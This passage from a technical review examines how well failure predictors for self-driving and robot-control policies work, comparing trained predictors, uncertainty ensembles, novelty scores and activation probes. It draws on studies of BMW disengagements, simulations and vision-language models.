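Kuhn's analysis of the errors suggests that the classifier relied heavily on speed. On average, BMW's cars drove more slowly before a disengagement than during normal driving, and they began to brake about six seconds before it. The average speed was more than 50% higher in the failures the classifier missed than in those it caught, and it raised false alarms mostly when the car was slow. It also tended to make errors during left turns. The car waiting to turn across traffic is therefore a hard case for this predictor, because it moves slowly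 whether the policy is about to misjudge the van or let it pass.

### Adding the camera

In the next study, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) added camera images to the predictor's input. They trained one classifier on the images and another on the car's state, then averaged their failure probabilities. They found that the camera model recognised difficult places, such as crowded intersections, several seconds ahead, while the state model detected sudden braking or swerving just before a failure. On 14 hours of BMW driving, the combined model predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a 20% false positive rate.

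The camera model takes four greyscale frames, one second apart, and subtracts each frame from the next. The three differences become the colour channels of a single picture, in which a car cutting in stands out and the unchanging road almost disappears. Kuhn adapted ResNet50, an image classifier trained on more than a million ordinary photographs, to label these pictures as failure or success. In the thesis, this model alone had an AUROC of 0.917 and flagged more than 82% of failures seven seconds ahead. Maps of the image regions that most influenced its labels highlighted traffic lights, nearby cars and, in one case, the area around a construction crane.

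Kuhn compared these predictors with two methods that do not learn from failures. Fridman and colleagues had developed the first, which ran a separate steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot and used disagreement between the two as a warning. They reported 90% accuracy on highways five seconds before a disengagement. When Kuhn rebuilt the method with BMW's data, its AUROC was only 0.578. The second method used the spread of five steering networks' outputs as a warning and had an AUROC of 0.635.

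Kuhn concludes that recorded failures are worth collecting, and the size of the gap supports him. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether the BMW system could have predicted its own failures, because the five networks were substitutes that Kuhn had trained to imitate the system's steering. Their disagreement measured their own uncertainty rather than that of the system driving the car.

### What "85 percent, seven seconds ahead" means

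TUM claimed in March 2021 that the system predicted critical situations with "better than 85 percent accuracy" up to seven seconds ahead. The number matches the paper, but the announcement left out the 20% false positive rate. A later version in Kuhn's thesis, which also uses the car's planned paths, flagged more than 86% of failures seven seconds ahead with a false positive rate below 15%.

Both sets of figures come from data in which half the sequences ended in a disengagement. The 2,549 failure sequences make up about seven of the 14 hours. In ordinary driving, the last ten seconds before a disengagement are a tiny fraction of the time. If one in every 1,000 ten-second stretches ended in a disengagement (about one every 2.8 hours), and the predictor made one decision per stretch, the published rates would mean about 235 false alarms for every genuine one. The later version would still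 raise about 175.

Choosing successes at random from normal driving also made the task easier. Such driving is often fast and uneventful, so a predictor can identify many failures by recognising slow, complicated traffic. A harder test would compare the junctions where the car failed with similar junctions that it handled well. Kuhn also doesn't describe separating the training and test data by road, so a camera model might have learned to recognise places near Munich where the prototype often failed. That could help a fleet that always drives the same streets, but it wouldn't show that the predictor works elsewhere. Liang and colleagues kept their training and test routes apart for this reason.

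Kuhn's failures include automatic disengagements, which BMW's safety checks triggered, and manual ones, in which the safety driver took over. The automatic checks can respond to low confidence in detected objects, poor sensor data or too little distance to another vehicle, so in those cases the predictor is partly learning to anticipate a warning that the car would have given anyway. The safety driver's interventions matter more, because the car would have kept driving. Kuhn gives no breakdown of the two and suggests distinguishing them in future work, so his results do not show how often the predictor caught failures that BMW's checks missed.

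Seven seconds is long compared with the one or two seconds that Liang and colleagues' probe typically gave. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 97 metres in that time. Seven seconds may still be too short for a driver who has stopped paying attention. Kuhn cites research in which drivers took up to 40 seconds to regain control, and he suggests that the car could use the time to switch to more cautious driving.

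### Reading the planned path

The third study in the series, *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021), used the car's planned path. BMW's system produces a new plan ten times a second, with 30 points covering the next three seconds. If the system has not settled on how to pass an obstacle, successive plans may swing from one side to the other while the car is still driving straight. An LSTM takes three seconds of these plans as input. The data covered more than six months of test drives and, according to Kuhn, 2,624 disengagements.

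This is a borderline case of an outside predictor. It still counts as black-box and would work on any system that exposes its plans, but those plans reflect the policy's representation of the van and its decision about when to turn. Steinbach's description no longer fits a predictor that tracks changes in the car's plans.

Kuhn found that planned paths bent more sharply before failures. The average bend was about 25 degrees during normal driving and more than 45 degrees in the last four seconds before a disengagement. A classifier that used only the sharpness and length of single plans had an AUROC of 0.719. Tracking these two measures over time raised it to 0.779, and giving the LSTM the full paths raised it to 0.872.

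The planned-path predictor had an accuracy of 79.6%, so with equal numbers of failures and successes, its rates of missed failures and false alarms average about 20%. It did better than the motion predictor when the disengagement was more than three seconds away, and slightly worse within three seconds. This is consistent with indecision appearing in the plans a few seconds before it appears in the car's movement.

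Kuhn also tested every combination of the three predictors on the same data, averaging their scores with equal weight:

| Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| Motion and paths | 81.1% | 0.883 | 9.7 ms |
| Motion and images | 88.2% | 0.953 | 63.3 ms |
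| Paths and images | 88.8% | 0.956 | 65.4 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

The camera was the best single source, and adding either of the others improved prediction substantially. Once the predictor had images and motion, adding the planned paths raised AUROC by only 0.003. This suggests that a predictor with data on the road and the car's movement can do without the policy's output. However, averaging the outputs of three separate classifiers is a crude way to combine evidence, because it cannot check the plan against the scene. A single network that received all three inputs could detect that a plan was wrong for a particular scene, such as a left turn into the path of a van visible in the image.

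### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

All these predictors need failures to learn from, and a good policy produces few. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants to show that its car crashes less than once in 100 million miles. Ordinary testing would take at least 100 million miles of driving, and collecting enough crashes to train a predictor would take many times more.

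Their solution is to learn from earlier versions of the same policy, which fail more often. They train a predictor f(x, θ), where x describes the situation at the start of a drive and θ describes the version of the policy, mainly how far its training had progressed. In the simplest case, the probability of failure splits into two parts:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of the situation and h(θ) is the weakness of the policy. Suppose an early version crashes on 20% of runs on a track with a hairpin bend and on 1% of runs on a gentle track. If the final version is 100 times more reliable on both, its crash rates are 0.2% and 0.01%. The hairpin track is still 20 times more dangerous than the gentle one. But collecting ten crashes on it takes about 50 runs with the early version and 5,000 with the final one.

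Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The policy received 15 numbers describing the car's position, its speed and the shape of the nearby track. There were no other cars, and a failure was any collision with a wall. The predictor was a small network that learned from the last 150,000 training drives. To find a failure of the finished policy, the predictor scored 1,000 randomly generated tracks and chose the one with the highest predicted risk. If the policy completed that track safely, the predictor scored 1,000 new tracks and chose again.

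Across five policies, this search needed a median of 5 drives to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The improvement ranged from 65-fold to 250-fold. In the median case, the search took 1.1 minutes, plus about five minutes to train the predictor, compared with 2.7 hours for random testing.

The predictor also helped measure the overall crash rate. Uesato and colleagues more often tested tracks that it rated as risky, but gave each crash on them less weight to correct for the biased choice of tracks. They needed 750 drives, compared with 11,000 for random testing, to get an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. This suggests that the predictor covered most of the ways the policy could fail. If it had given very low scores to tracks that caused many of the crashes, the estimate would have been unreliable.

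As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, the method depends on the weaker versions failing in ways related to the final one. It also scores a track before the drive begins, so it can help choose tests but cannot warn a driver in traffic. It is still relevant to live prediction because the failures of one policy helped predict those of a better one, without access to either policy's activations.

### Checking the paths of end-to-end policies

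The BMW studies and the racing experiment predate VAD and the other end-to-end policies that researchers use today. More recent work has applied outside checks to these newer systems. One example is Advani and colleagues' output-and-state baseline, which descends directly from the BMW predictors.

*Argus* (2025) describes a framework that checks an end-to-end driving system's planned paths from outside and can take over from it. Its Hazard Monitor runs alongside the driving system and builds its own bird's-eye view of the road. A Takeover Gate receives the planned paths and determines whether the system keeps control or a Hazard Mitigator replaces it. In tests with three end-to-end systems, the framework improved their driving and prevented some violations.

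The Hazard Monitor took an average of 365 milliseconds per check, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about five metres. When it was given information about the surroundings directly, the time fell to 3.85 milliseconds, so almost all the time was spent perceiving the road a second time. Liang and colleagues' probe needed only a few milliseconds because the policy had already done that work. The hardware may differ, but the gap is large enough to support their claim that a probe saves computation. The Hazard Monitor runs in parallel, so it doesn't slow down the policy, but its warnings still arrive later. Its advantage is that its view of the road doesn't depend on what the policy detected, which is one reason safety engineers favour independent checkers.

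### When failures are scarce or the policy changes

The most practical objection to the BMW approach is the amount of data it requires. A fleet had to drive for six months to produce about 2,500 disengagements, and Kuhn accepts that smaller projects would struggle to match this. Failures also become harder to collect as the cars improve. If BMW's cars became ten times more reliable, the same fleet would need about five years to collect as many. SelfOracle learns only from normal driving, so it doesn't need failures, but it also learns nothing about where the policy actually fails. Simulation is another way to get failures, and Liang and colleagues use it to train their probe. The objection therefore applies as much to trained probes as to trained outside predictors.

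A second objection is that what the predictor has learned may no longer hold after developers retrain the policy. The mildest case is an update that makes the policy safer everywhere by the same factor. Suppose a policy fails on 10 of 1,000 left turns, and the predictor flags 108 turns, including 8 of the failures. After an update that makes every turn ten times safer, the predictor flags the same 108 turns, but on average fewer than one of them ends in a failure. It ranks the turns as well as before, so its AUROC hardly changes, but the share of alarms that are genuine falls from 7.4% to 0.7%. Uesato and colleagues found a similar effect, in which predictors trained on weaker policies typically overestimated the risk of the final one. Developers can correct for this by raising the alarm threshold, although they need some new failures to know by how much.

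An update that changes where the policy fails is a more serious problem. Retraining might teach the car to wait for the van but make it hesitate halfway across the junction. The old predictor would keep warning about oncoming vans and would have no examples of the new mistake. Updates can also undo earlier progress. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 successive versions of a policy that keeps a simulated humanoid standing, and found that later versions were not always more reliable.

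In the same humanoid experiments, one method repeated the starting positions from which earlier versions of a policy had fallen. It needed a median of 10,000 attempts to find a fall by the final version, compared with 110,000 for random testing and 33 for the trained predictor. For one policy, none of the old failures recurred. These results suggest that a list of past failures loses much of its value as the policy learns to handle them, while a model of what those failures had in common can remain useful. In driving, a record of the junctions where an old version failed is therefore likely to become outdated sooner than a predictor that has learned what makes left turns difficult.

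A predictor's input probably also affects how well it works after a policy update. A predictor that uses camera images scores the scene, which looks much the same before and after the update. One that uses the car's motion or planned path also depends on the policy's driving style. Kuhn's motion predictor treated low speed as a sign of trouble, so an update that made the car approach junctions more slowly might trigger more alarms even if the driving became safer.

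A probe is likely to be even more fragile. Speed and steering angle mean the same thing in every version of the software, but retraining can change what each of a policy's activations represents. The probe's weights may then become useless, even if the new policy fails in the same situations. This favors the outside predictor, though the argument rests more on reasoning than on measurements. BMW's prototype software may well have changed during the six months of recording, but Kuhn pooled all the drives and did not report results by version. The direct test would be to train both kinds of predictor on the failures of one release, leave them unchanged, and score them on the next.

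## Whether a policy's own uncertainty is enough without examples of failure

Liang and colleagues' probe and the BMW predictors both need recorded failures, which are slow to collect. A warning based on the policy's own uncertainty might not need them. If a policy trained only to drive produces unstable outputs in situations it cannot handle, developers could build an alarm based on that instability before the car has ever crashed.

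### Dropout sampling and ensembles

A steering network normally outputs one angle, with no sign of how reliable it is. One way to estimate its uncertainty is dropout sampling. Dropout is a training technique that switches off some of the network's neurons at random at each step. Developers usually turn it off after training, but in dropout sampling they leave it on and run each camera image through the network several times. Different neurons are off in each run, so the angle varies slightly. The average angle becomes the steering command, and the variance is the measure of uncertainty.

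An ensemble gets its variety from training instead. Developers train several networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Every network processes each image, and the variance of their outputs is again the measure of uncertainty. Training pushes all the networks towards the same output on images like those in the data, but their outputs can differ on other images.

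Suppose the five networks in an ensemble each predict a steering angle, where positive means left. On a gentle bend like many in the training data, they output 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees, which have a variance of 0.4. On a snow-covered road they output −10, −4, 2, 8 and 14 degrees, which have a variance of 72. An alarm with a variance threshold of 10 would flag the snowy road but not the bend. Now suppose the networks output 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees on a sharp bend that needs 25. The variance is 0.4 again, so any threshold low enough to catch this error would also raise an alarm on the gentle bend.

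Developers can set the threshold from normal driving alone. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, recorded uncertainty scores on sunny laps of a simulated track and fitted a probability distribution to them. They chose a threshold that normal driving should rarely exceed, such as once in 1,000 readings.

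### The best results for uncertainty

Grewal and colleagues tested both methods on DAVE-2, a small Nvidia network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. The car had to stay on the track at a constant 30 miles per hour. Of the 265 failures, some happened in severe weather or darkness, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and the rest in sunshine, with networks whose training the experimenters had deliberately damaged.

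The comparison included SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle scores how poorly an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image. Stocco and colleagues reported that in their original tests it predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with false alarms in 1% of normal driving. ThirdEye is a white-box method that maps which parts of the image influenced the steering and computes a score from that map.

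The table gives the share of failures each method caught, followed by the share of its alarms that were genuine. Both are averages over predictions made one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Predictor | Severe weather | Milder weather | Damaged networks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% | 92% / 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% | 94% / 78% |
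| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% | 94% / 96% |
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% | 79% / 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% | 88% / 24% |

The ensembles did best overall. Dropout sampling caught almost as many failures, but nearly two-thirds of its alarms were false. The five-network ensemble gave more false alarms than genuine ones in severe weather, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with few networks. In milder weather, it caught every failure one second ahead but only 70% three seconds ahead.

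SelfOracle did worst on the damaged networks, where the images showed an ordinary sunny track and the fault lay in the network. The ensemble caught 92% of these failures, but this is weaker evidence for monitoring the policy than it looks because, as the paper describes it, the ensemble did not contain the damaged network that was driving. The failures came from simulations recorded for an earlier study, and Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their ensembles, keeping only those that could drive several laps without a mistake. These healthy networks received the same images as SelfOracle, and they may have disagreed because the car was already drifting towards the edge of the road, a position they had rarely met in training. The result shows that disagreement is a better signal than reconstruction error, but it does not show that a faulty policy's own uncertainty can reveal its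 faults.

Grewal and colleagues set their thresholds without examples of failure, but they used failures to choose which methods to report. They tried 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles at up to five thresholds each, and reported the versions that predicted the failures best. A developer without failures could not make that choice. It is also unclear where the false alarms came from, because the paper states in one passage that they were counted on normal laps and in another that precision was measured in abnormal conditions. If the first is right, the figures do not measure how often an ensemble would raise an alarm in snow that the car handled well.

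Running five copies of DAVE-2 took 2.5 milliseconds per image, less than SelfOracle's 12.8, but modern planners are far larger. Liang and colleagues' timings imply that VAD takes about 213 milliseconds per frame on an A100 processor, so five copies run one after another would take more than a second.

Kuhn's ensemble of five steering networks predicted BMW's disengagements with an AUROC of only 0.635. As in the simulated tests, these networks were substitutes for the system that was driving, so the use of substitutes does not explain the difference in results. The kind of failure is a more likely reason, because snow and damaged training put the simulated car in situations unlike its training data, whereas BMW's disengagements happened in everyday traffic around Munich.

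### Teaching a predictor where the policy fails

Hecker and colleagues directly compared dropout uncertainty with a predictor trained on failures. They used about 150,000 short camera sequences from a car driven in Switzerland, each with the matching speed and steering angle. Their driving model took four frames and the car's recent speed and steering as input, and its steering was off by 3.66 degrees on average.

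The driving model was trained on one third of the sequences. The failure predictor was trained on another third, using a record of each time the driving model departed from the human driver by more than a set limit. Both were tested on the last third.

Keeping the predictor's training data separate from the driving model's matters because the driving model can partly memorise the drives it was trained on. Suppose it exceeds the limit on 2% of its own 50,000 training sequences and on 20% of new ones. A predictor trained on those same sequences would have 1,000 failures to learn from, compared with 10,000 in the same number of new sequences. Many busy junctions would also be labelled safe because the driving model had memorised what the human did there, so the predictor would learn that busy junctions are safe and give no warning at new ones. Setting an uncertainty threshold on the policy's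 training data creates the same problem, because the policy is likely to be unusually stable on that data.

To test the predictor, Hecker and colleagues handed the scenes it rated most hazardous to the human driver. They compared this with handing over the same amount of driving at regular intervals, and with handing over the scenes where dropout uncertainty was highest. The trained predictor performed significantly better than both, which they attribute to its being trained for the purpose. They show its advantage over dropout only as a plotted curve, but give figures for its safety gain over regular handovers:

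| Driving handed over | Limits of 5° and 2 km/h | Limits of 7° and 3 km/h | Limits of 10° and 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.9% | +23.1% | +52.5% |
| 20% | +15.1% | +51.2% | +117.4% |
| 30% | +23.8% | +78.7% | +195.0% |
| 40% | +34.9% | +116.2% | +349.9% |

The paper does not define the gain, but the figures make sense if they compare the failures that remain. They cannot compare the failures avoided, because handing over 40% of the driving at regular intervals should avoid about 40% of failures, and even a perfect predictor could avoid only 2.5 times as many, a gain of 150%. Handing over 10% of the driving at regular intervals leaves about 90% of failures, so a gain of 52.5% would mean that the trained predictor leaves 90/1.525, or 59%. On this reading, handing over the most hazardous tenth of the driving avoids about 41% of failures under the loosest limits and 16% under the strictest.

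Hecker and colleagues suggest that the strict limits gave smaller gains because small, random differences in how people steer had too much influence. The gains may also have been smaller because more scenes count as failures under strict limits. If 60% of scenes count as failures, even a perfect predictor that hands over 10% of the driving can avoid only a sixth of them.

### Ignorance and noise

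A policy can fail at junctions without any sign of uncertainty. Hecker and colleagues' driving model failed more often there, partly because it had no information about the driver's route. Suppose half the drivers at a junction turned the wheel 90 degrees left and half turned it 90 degrees right. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by outputting the average, which is straight ahead. Every network in an ensemble learns this average, so their outputs are nearly identical and wrong every time. A predictor trained on failures only has to learn that the model's steering is often wrong at junctions. Hecker and colleagues similarly say that predicting failure is easier than predicting the correct driving decision.

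When some drivers turn left at a junction and others turn right, researchers call the spread in their choices aleatoric uncertainty, which more training cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A policy that outputs probabilities can represent an even split by assigning 50% to each direction, but those probabilities still mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose drivers split evenly at some junctions, while at others a sign sends everyone left or everyone right. A policy that has not learned to read the sign will assign 50% to each direction at both kinds of junction, although it could have learned to predict the direction only at the junctions with signs.

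*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) proposes a way to separate uncertainty caused by missing information from real variation in what drivers do. It trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question and lets the model use one answer when predicting the other, which the paper calls cheating. If drivers split evenly between left and right, knowing that one turned left leaves the probability that the next will turn left at 50%. If they are all following a sign that the model can't read, one driver's left turn raises that probability to 100%. Cheating therefore improves the prediction only when the model is missing information.

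The probability that both drivers turn left is 0.25 at the first kind of junction and 0.5 at the second. If the first answer didn't help predict the second, it would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Subtracting this leaves 0 and 0.25, which measures the model's ignorance at each kind of junction. The paper proves that a well-calibrated model of pairs, one whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, can bound how far its predictions are from the true probabilities.

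The method is hard to apply to driving because it needs two independent answers for the same scene. A recorded drive contains only one, and no two drivers meet the same van at the same distance and speed. An ensemble doesn't need paired answers, but it gives only a rough estimate of ignorance because its networks share their data and design. If the training drives contained few fast-approaching vans, all five networks might learn the same mistake of turning in front of one.

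### Confident errors in newer planners

More recent work examines planners that choose a whole path rather than a steering angle. It includes REDOUBT, a safety-validation method presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, and *Centaur* (2025), which tested how well several uncertainty measures identify a planner's failures. The best was cluster entropy, which measures how widely the planner spreads probability over five groups of possible paths. It ranges from zero, when one group has all the probability, to about 1.6, when all five have an equal share.

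With an alarm threshold of 0.8, cluster entropy identified 62.8% of the scenes in which the planner would score zero on a driving benchmark and missed the other 37.2%. The planner may have been undecided in some of the missed scenes, because an even split between waiting at the line and turning has an entropy of only 0.69, which triggers no alarm. Lowering the threshold would catch such cases but produce more false alarms, and it would still miss a planner that gave 97% probability to the wrong path.

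*Centaur* also reports that the overall driving score fell when a cautious fallback path replaced the planner's choice in uncertain scenes. The score fell further with the uncertainty measures that identified more failures. Catching more failures does not help if the fallback is worse than what the planner would usually have done. The paper's own method instead adjusts the planner during the drive to reduce its uncertainty, but in one example this failed to correct a wrong prediction made with confidence.

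### Glare, fog and misplaced confidence

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take images and text and can answer questions about a scene. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models become less confident when the camera image is poor. The study added glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions to the images in four sets of driving questions.

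They scored each answer's uncertainty with a method that combines the spread of the model's probabilities with a measure of how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to the answer. AUROC here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. Glare had the strongest effect on questions about nuScenes images:

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | AUROC, clean | AUROC, glare |
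|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 0.670 | 0.600 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 0.635 | 0.551 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 0.647 | 0.521 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 0.517 | 0.552 |

For four of the five models, uncertainty predicted errors less well when glare was present. The exception was Nvidia's Alpamayo, which was built for driving, but its uncertainty was close to chance at predicting errors even without glare. On questions from French driving-theory tests, no model's uncertainty predicted errors with an AUROC above 0.573, with or without damaged images.

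The average gap between Qwen's confidence and its accuracy was 49.5 percentage points on clean images and 63.4 with glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence barely changed, from about 92% on clean images to 93% with glare, even though glare obscured visual information and accuracy fell by more than 12 points.

A small gap between confidence and accuracy does not make confidence a useful warning either. A model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time has no gap, yet its confidence does not distinguish its errors from its correct answers. DriveFusionQA came close to this pattern with glare, when its gap narrowed slightly but its AUROC fell from 0.616 to 0.549. Making a model more accurate did not always help. When Mammen and colleagues strengthened the image regions the models attended to, Alpamayo's accuracy on the clean driving-theory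 questions rose by 7.4 percentage points, but its confidence became less reliable.

All these results concern answers to questions. Alpamayo can also plan paths, but Mammen and colleagues did not test whether its confidence in a path behaves the same way.

### Learning only from successes

Uncertainty is one way to predict failures without examples of them. Another is to learn what a policy's activations look like when things go well and raise an alarm when they look different. This is a novelty score like SelfOracle's, but computed from the policy's activations instead of the camera image. It looks unpromising for driving so far, since Advani and colleagues found that such scores did little better than chance on VAD. Such scores have worked better in robot manipulation.

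*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores that need no examples of failure. The first is the Mahalanobis distance between the current activations and their average on the training data, which accounts for how much each activation normally varies. For example, a value of 15 is much more unusual for an activation that is usually 10 give or take 1 than for one that is usually 10 give or take 5. Like the temporal-consistency baseline for driving, the second score measures how much successive plans disagree, here over the movements that both plans cover. The method raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

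In tests on six physical tasks with two robot-control models, the detector's PR-AUC ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect detector. Comparing plans worked well when the robot moved jerkily, while the activation score was often better when the robot repeated the same unsuccessful action. On a large simulated benchmark, adding the activation score gave earlier warnings for one model but not for the other. The detector added only one to three milliseconds per plan, while competing methods needed 32 samples.

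Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can miss failures in which both activations and actions look consistent, such as when a robot confidently stops before finishing its task. The driving equivalent would be a car that steadily plans to turn in front of a van. No measure of instability will detect this failure, and a novelty score will detect it only if the scene is also unusual.

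*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of failures for a more limited purpose. It attaches a small network to a frozen robot-control model and trains the network on successful demonstrations, where each moment is labelled with its own random string of +1s and −1s. If a moment is unlike any other, the network can memorise its string. If four very similar moments have the labels +1, +1, −1 and +1 in one position, the best single prediction is their average, 0.5, which gives a square of 0.25, compared with 1 for the unique moment. On average, the squared output equals one divided by the number of similar moments, so a high score means that the robot's situation is rare among the successful demonstrations.

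The score also accounts for how many steps the robot has completed, because an open gripper is normal before the robot grasps a cup and a bad sign afterwards. Finally, a formula with two adjustable numbers turns the score into a probability of success. Fitting those two numbers is the only stage that uses examples of failure.

VLAConf's AUROC for failures averaged 0.876 over three sets of simulated tasks, compared with 0.731 for a linear classifier trained on labelled successes and failures using the same model's activations. The formula doesn't change the order of the scores, so VLAConf's ability to rank attempts came from successes alone. This is the best evidence here that a predictor can do without failures. It doesn't show that examples of failure add little, because the linear classifier had only the small calibration set to learn from. Driving also lacks the fixed sequence of steps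 that helps VLAConf judge whether a situation is normal.

Huang and colleagues also tested using the score to decide when the robot needed help. On ten simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 88.7% of attempts on its own. Success rose to 94.7% when an expert model briefly took over in the riskiest 10% of attempts, compared with 89.7% when it took over in a random 9%. They chose the riskiest attempts after seeing each one in full, which a robot in operation could not do. More help was not always better, since success was only 92.0% when the expert took over in 30% of attempts.

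### Learning from near misses

A predictor can also learn from how close the policy comes to failing. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) train a monitor to forecast a safety metric, which measures how far the system is from breaking a safety rule. They studied a lane-keeping car and an aircraft taxiing along a runway. If the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centre line, the metric is its distance from the line in metres minus 5, so it is −4 when the aircraft is 1 metre off and zero at the limit.

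The black-box monitor uses the learned component's recent outputs, recent values of the metric, and conditions such as the weather to forecast a range of possible future values for the metric. The alarm depends on the worst of these. For example, if the average forecast puts the aircraft 4 metres from the line but the worst 5% put it more than 5.2 metres away, a cautious monitor can raise an alarm even though the average is safe. Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models and found that a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed for forecasting, predicted imminent violations most accurately.

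A monitor that forecasts the gap to other vehicles can learn from every second of driving, including seconds in which nothing goes wrong. A left turn that clears the van by half a metre counts as a success under SelfOracle, and probably in a record of disengagements, but it gives this monitor a clear example of a narrow gap. Xiong and colleagues' RiskMonitor similarly learns from plans that were never carried out but would have brought the car too close to another road user. Developers of both kinds of monitor must decide in advance what to measure, and one trained to forecast the gap to other vehicles would learn nothing about running a red light on an empty road.

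## Whether internal activations add anything to outputs and vehicle state

Liang and colleagues' probe and Kuhn's predictors for BMW both rank dangerous moments well above safe ones. These results don't show whether a developer who already records the planned path and the car's motion would get better warnings by also reading the activations. The order in which a policy computes its plan partly answers that question.

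### What activations can and cannot contain

A deterministic policy always produces the same plan from the same inputs. It computes its activations A from the observation history H, which consists of all the camera images, vehicle states and route commands it has received. It then computes its output O from the activations. Each step can lose information about a coming failure Y, but no step can add any. The data-processing inequality states this formally:

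I(O; Y) ≤ I(A; Y) ≤ I(H; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y.

Suppose a policy plans exactly the same path for 100 left turns. In 50 of them, its activations represent a van as close, and 20% of these turns fail. In the other 50, they represent the van as far away, and none fail. A predictor given only the path assigns every turn a 10% chance of failure, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per turn. A predictor that also uses the activations assigns 20% or 0%, which leaves an average of 0.36 bits. The activations therefore add 0.11 bits of information about failure per turn. The camera images also show how close the van is, so a predictor that extracted all the relevant information from them would gain nothing from the activations.

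A baseline that uses the policy's outputs and the vehicle's state also has the car's speed and acceleration, which the policy may have discarded before the layer that a probe reads. The activations and the baseline can then each contain information that the other lacks. The relevant quantity is I(A; Y | O, S), the information that the activations A add about failure Y beyond the outputs O and the vehicle's state S. It is never negative, but finding its size requires an experiment.

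When a policy samples randomly, its activations contain information that the observation history does not. Some robot-control models start from random noise and refine it into actions, so two runs on the same images can produce different plans, and the activations contain information about which plan the model drew. This gives a white-box predictor an advantage over one that sees only the camera images, but a much smaller advantage over one that sees the plan, because the plan itself reflects the random draw.

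### Information that a small predictor can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that on this assumption an encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted text. They propose measuring information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all linear classifiers:

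I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains when the best predictor in V has access to X. It equals the lowest average −log p that any predictor in V can achieve, where p is the probability the predictor assigned to the actual outcome. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors without access to X.

The best theoretical argument for a probe is that processing can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. Usable information therefore does not obey the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is not a contradiction, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A policy's perception network does something similar for camera images. A linear probe could hardly find the van among millions of pixels, but may find it easily among a few hundred activations.

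The same argument also applies to the policy's outputs. The planning head reduces the 512 activations to twelve numbers. If these retain most of the information relevant to failure, they may be easier for a small predictor to use than the activations.

The amount of training data matters too. The best possible predictor can ignore an unhelpful input, but a trained predictor has to learn from examples which inputs to ignore. Xu and colleagues' bound on the error of an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the flexibility of the predictors. Advani and colleagues used a network whose first layer has 128 units. Adding 512 activations to their baseline's 24 inputs increases the number of weights in that layer from 3,072 to 68,608, all learned from the same recordings. If adding activations leaves the score unchanged, they may contain no new information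 about failure, or they may contain some that the network can't learn to use from so few recordings.

### How to measure incremental value

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing* why it can be misleading to compare a predictor trained on the activations with one trained on the outputs. Suppose the outputs reveal 80 of 100 failures and the activations reveal 30. The activations look far worse, but if 20 of those 30 are failures that the outputs miss, the two together reveal all 100. Conversely, activations that reveal 80 failures add nothing if the developer's baseline already reveals the same 80.

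Hewitt and colleagues train one predictor on the baseline B and another on the baseline combined with the activations, and report the difference in performance:

Perf([B; A]) − Perf([B; 0])

The 0 stands for a string of zeros that takes the place of the activations. The difference is the incremental value of the activations.

Researchers had found that the second layer of the language model ELMo contained less information about parts of speech than the first. Comparing each layer separately with the model's input layer showed a drop from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. When Hewitt and colleagues measured only what each layer added to the input layer, the drop was smaller, from 0.22 to 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent loss was information that the input layer already supplied.

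### The audit by Advani, Hogale and Kumar

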